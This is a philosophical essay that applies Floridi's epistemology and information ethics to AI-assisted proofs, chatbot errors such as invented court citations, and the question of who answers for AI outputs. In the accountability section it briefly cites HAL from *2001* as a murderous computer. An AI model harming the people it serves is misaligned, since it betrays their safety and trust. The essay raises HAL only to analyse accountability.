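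He also ties knowing something to being able to build and defend an account of it. He therefore gives makers more credit than Plato did, since Plato thought the user of an object knows it better than the craftsman. Floridi's later work develops this into the idea of maker's knowledge. For instance, a cook who has just salted the soup knows that it is salty without tasting it. Prompting an AI system doesn't automatically give anyone this knowledge. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but he had not mastered some of the parts that Claude supplied, so at most he had maker's knowledge of the rest.

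### The infosphere and responsibility for it

Floridi calls the whole environment of information, online and offline, the infosphere. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he proposes four principles for protecting it from entropy, by which he means the destruction or corruption of what it contains, not the entropy of physics. People ought not to cause entropy, and they ought to prevent it, remove it, and help informational entities and the infosphere as a whole to flourish.

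The court cases that chatbots invented show what each principle might require. A lawyer should not file a brief that cites them. Courts should check citations to keep fake cases out of judgments, and correct any judgment that relied on one. Governments could enrich the infosphere by making real judgments free to search.

A common objection to Floridi's ethics is that it assigns moral worth to too many things. He counts everything that exists as an informational entity with some moral worth, including pebbles and computer viruses. He replies that this worth can be minimal and that other considerations can override it. This reply makes the view less strange but also less useful, because his principles don't tell people how to weigh one entity against another. For example, they don't settle whether to publish a database of fake citations that helps researchers study AI errors but might mislead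 a careless lawyer.

These principles concern conduct and don't test whether a claim is true. A company could document its chatbot thoroughly, monitor it and compensate anyone it harmed, and the chatbot could still be wrong about a drug. The parts of Floridi's work that help decide whether to believe the chatbot are his definition of information, his correctness theory and his network theory.

Floridi's ethics also treats some machines as agents. According to Dixon, Floridi thinks HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could be accountable for what it did without being responsible for it. Whether HAL counts as an agent depends on the level of abstraction, and it can qualify by how it behaves and changes state. A magnetic strip that holds a knife to a wall isn't an agent at any level of abstraction. To be responsible and open to blame, HAL would also need a mental life with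 intentions of its own.

Harm can also result from many small actions, none of them wrong in itself. Floridi has proposed that everyone who contributed to such a harm should count as responsible at first, whether or not they intended it, much as strict liability law can hold a manufacturer liable without proof of fault. This gives everyone involved a reason to check the others' work. But it can spread blame too evenly, so somebody still has to divide up the responsibility afterwards. A helpdesk worker who logged a complaint about Horizon contributed to the system, but far less depended on her than on the managers who kept quiet about its faults.

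### Trading certainty against scope

Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. On this view, engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without knowing what a plate is. In 2025 Floridi suggested a limit on how reliable AI systems can be, though he doesn't infer from their lack of intelligence that they are unreliable.

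Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, starts from a contrast between two kinds of AI. Symbolic systems follow explicit rules and can prove their results correct, but only for narrow, fully formalised inputs. Generative systems accept and produce almost any text or image, but they offer only statistical guarantees. Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, is one of his examples of the first kind. AlphaCode, which writes programs for many sorts of problem, is an example of the second, and people have to test or review what it produces. He suspects that no system can combine perfect certainty with very wide scope, and states this as an inequality for a system M:

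C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

C(M) is certainty, which equals 1 minus the chance of error on the worst possible input. If a system is wrong 30 per cent of the time on its worst question, C is 0.7, even if it gets everything else right. S(M) is scope, the sum of the Kolmogorov complexities of the possible inputs and outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. The constant k is supposed to be the same for every system, but nobody has determined its value.

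If C is 1, scope can be no greater than k, so any system with a wider scope must make mistakes that training cannot remove. Floridi concludes that regulators should require companies to measure and manage the risk of accidents in self-driving cars, rather than demand a car that never has one. He also wants benchmarks to report how much a system covers as well as how often it is right.

The inequality is much stronger than this informal claim. If a system has a scope of 100k, its certainty can be at most 0.01, so it must be wrong about 99 per cent of the time on its worst question. But that may be the only question it gets wrong, so the inequality doesn't limit how often the system is right on average and can't be used to predict how often a user will meet an error.

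The formula also seems to have a simple counterexample. A program that looks up names in a telephone directory and always returns the printed number has a certainty of 1. If the numbers are random, the shortest program that produces the list of outputs is about as long as the list itself. The lookup program's scope therefore grows with every entry, and with a long enough directory it would exceed any fixed k. Floridi restricts the conjecture to systems that are "sufficiently expressive", which might exclude a directory, but then he needs an exact definition of that phrase.

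Floridi supports the conjecture with established results, including Turing's on the halting problem and the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others across every conceivable task. These results make some trade-off plausible, but none implies this inequality. Floridi calls it unproved and suspects it may turn out to be only a regularity observed in practice.

Floridi reports that Alberto Messina found errors in the first version of the formula, which Floridi then corrected. Messina also suggested measuring scope with Shannon's information instead of Kolmogorov complexity. Floridi agrees that this would be easier to compute, but he left the idea for Messina to develop.

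Even if some version of the conjecture is true, people can still use fallible systems to establish individual results with certainty. Floridi recommends designs in which a small, formally verified core works with a broader system that may make mistakes, such as a car that combines a verified braking controller with a neural network that interprets camera images. Alpöge's proof fits this pattern, because Claude could propose any argument and Lean's kernel rejected the faulty ones. The car is less secure, because the verified controller gets no signal to brake if the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

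### The case for joint knowledge

Several writers argue that people and AI systems now produce knowledge together. Granata (2025), in *Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge*, calls the agency of AI "derivative yet consequential". It is derivative because people supply the purposes, the data and the rules, and consequential because the system influences which questions they ask and which answers they find.

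Floridi treats a machine's output as scaffolding for further work, including human checks and new hypotheses. This work requires a discipline he calls "epistemic stewardship", in which researchers record where an output came from, have others verify it independently, set up regular challenges to it, and limit what they delegate to machines according to the risk. They also state which parts of the work a person began and which a machine assisted. When an AI-assisted analysis turns out to be wrong, they look for the source of the error, such as an unrepresentative dataset, a leading prompt or a reviewer who skipped the replication.

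Much of this is ordinary good practice in science, and Granata builds on the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that scientific claims gain their standing through open and organised scrutiny. But the proposal is a conceptual argument, and Granata calls for studies that compare different forms of stewardship. Until researchers carry them out, it will remain unclear which of these measures reduce errors enough to justify the work.

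Dixon goes further and calls technologies such as search engines artificial epistemic agents. He uses Floridi's distinction to argue that they are accountable, but not responsible, for their effect on what people know. People should therefore evaluate them and check that their outputs meet the standards expected of other sources.

He is arguing against the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who thinks depending on a machine is unlike depending on a person, because a person can have a duty to get things right. Goldberg sees a machine as a product of other people's intellectual work and places the responsibility on those who designed and made it.

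Dixon comes close to Goldberg's position when he answers the objection that machines lack agency by describing them as extensions of systems that people designed. The remaining question is whether calling a machine accountable adds anything. People can test, recalibrate and throw away a thermometer without calling it an agent. The label might even do harm if it encouraged a company to blame its software. Goldberg's view seems preferable for deciding who must answer for a mistake. Dixon's is a useful reminder to test the machine itself as well as ask whether its makers were careful.

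### Plausible text without judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models are epistemic agents of any kind. A model repeatedly assigns a probability to each possible next token and picks one. They describe this as a random walk through a graph of words. The procedure does not distinguish true continuations from false ones. They conclude that a model produces plausible text, and that its statements are true only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when something outside the model constrains its output.

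They call the result "Epistemia", the feeling of knowing something without having judged it. A traditional search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer, so the reader may never notice that there was anything to judge. They expect that giving the model access to documents and tools will make its answers more convincing but will not give it judgement.

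The warning about readers is well founded, since people in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed how many of an AI system's claims were wrong. The argument about models is weaker. A model produces text by choosing one token at a time, but this leaves open what it computes to set the probabilities. A program that picks chess moves by probability can still play excellent chess. Finding out whether a language model represents anything about the world requires studying what happens inside it.

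Even if Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about models, people may still be able to gain knowledge by using them. They accept that outside constraints can tie a model's text to the facts, and Lean's kernel is an unusually strict constraint. Their criticism applies most directly to a chatbot whose answers nobody checks.

### Does knowledge need a human knower?

Virtue epistemologists define knowledge partly by the qualities of the person who has it. On a common version of the view, someone knows something if she reached the truth through her own ability and so deserves credit for it, as an archer deserves credit for a hit that comes from skill rather than a gust of wind. If a machine did all the work, it is unclear whose ability deserves the credit.

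Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, apply a related idea to AI-generated mathematics. They start from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that all explicit knowledge is rooted in tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words. A proof that a machine has found and a proof checker has accepted may have no such root in anyone, and they call such a proof "verified yet rootless".

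Their example is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, announced in July 2026 and found with an AI model called Fable. According to the conjecture, if a map made of polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, then another such map can reverse it. A brief calculation confirms the counterexample, but Terence Tao said that, presented this way, it looked like a "massive miracle", and he wrote an explanation to make sense of it for himself. He has also observed that people who get results by prompting often can't answer questions about them or give talks, which leads to fewer seminars and collaborations.

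Chuma and colleagues want language models to generate results, a special kind of memory to keep an auditable record, and a human community to judge what is worth having. In their view, the intellectual virtues needed for that judgement cannot be handed over to technology, and results exchanged only between machines reach at most an "animal" grade of knowledge. Two of the four authors work for Shuhari System, which sells hardware based on the memory they recommend, and this is a reason for caution about their remedy. Much of the diagnosis, however, comes from Tao, who has no stake in the hardware.

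However, people can develop explanations of a proof after it appears. Within weeks of Alpöge's release, mathematicians had shortened the code and begun to write explanations. Checking the formal statement and judging how far to trust the kernels also takes ability. People who learn in this way that a theorem is true deserve credit for learning it, even though they couldn't have found the proof. So there can be a knower, as virtue epistemologists require, without anyone following every step.

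The demand is harder to meet if no person is involved. Suppose two AI systems prove theorems and exchange them, and nobody reads the statements. Floridi says a textbook or Wikipedia contains knowledge because it contains information together with its account, and the same would apply to the systems' files. But he distinguishes containing knowledge from knowing, and in his 2012 paper he held that the artificial agents of the time could not be knowing subjects, because knowing seems to require understanding.

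Floridi counts dogs as knowers, as well as humans, and is open to future machines becoming knowers too. A dog that has fought with the neighbour's cat can know that the cat is nasty, because we can attribute to the dog both some understanding and an implicit memory of what happened.

It is unclear why Floridi should not extend the same generosity to an AI system. The network theory's test for a knower is whether she can answer "how come?" questions, and current chatbots answer such questions at length, sometimes correctly. To exclude chatbots, Floridi needs a further kind of understanding that dogs have and chatbots lack, but in that paper he asserts the difference without defining it. Until someone defines it, his theory does not settle whether machines are knowers. People can still decide whether they themselves know something they learned from a machine.

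### Applying the theory to a proof and a chatbot

Floridi published his theory of knowledge years before Alpöge's proof, so applying it to the proof takes some interpretation. The Riemann hypothesis is information if it is true, and the kernels' acceptance of the proof gives very good reason to believe that it is. The Lean code also contains an account of the hypothesis, because Floridi accepts a deduction from premises as an account. On his terms, the code therefore contains knowledge, as a textbook does.

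Whether any mathematician has that knowledge depends on Floridi's fourth condition, which requires her to hold the information that the proof accounts for the theorem. If she can hold this information without understanding the proof, she meets the condition, because she has learned that several kernels accepted the proof. But Floridi says that a student who memorises a geometrical proof without understanding it doesn't really know it. By that standard, nobody yet knew the whole of Alpöge's proof when he released it.

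A person can know that the theorem is true without knowing the proof. A mathematician who understands how the kernels work can explain why people may rely on the result, but not why the zeros lie where they do. Floridi requires an answer to the second question, so what he calls knowledge is close to what others call understanding. His theory is more helpful in describing what mathematicians still lack. In the terms of his network, the code contains all the answers, but people have learned few of them. Someone who has worked through Rubinstein's outline can answer more questions than someone who has only run the kernels, and so knows the theorem better.

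A chatbot might tell a man, without citing a source, that he can take a certain painkiller with his blood-pressure tablets. On Floridi's definition, this is information only if it is true, and even then the man is informed but doesn't yet know it. He can ask the chatbot for a reason, but its explanation counts as an account only if it is correct, and he can't check the explanation any better than he could check the original answer. He needs another source, such as the leaflet in the box or a pharmacist. If the pharmacist confirms the answer and explains why the two drugs don't interact, he knows it through her, and the chatbot has only given him something to ask about.

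Granata's argument for joint knowledge doesn't extend to this answer. He excludes cases where outsiders can't inspect where an output came from, and gives proprietary platforms such as OpenAI's as an example. Anyone can inspect Alpöge's code, but it doesn't record how Claude found the argument.

On Floridi's view, neither Claude nor the chatbot can be responsible for its output, because responsibility requires intentions. It seems to follow that Alpöge must answer for what he claimed about the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities for certifying that the formal statement is the real hypothesis. The company that sells the chatbot should answer for how it designed and tested the product, including the decision to let it give medical advice without sources. If the pharmacist repeats what a chatbot told her without checking it, she must answer for that too, because her customer came to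 her for a check.
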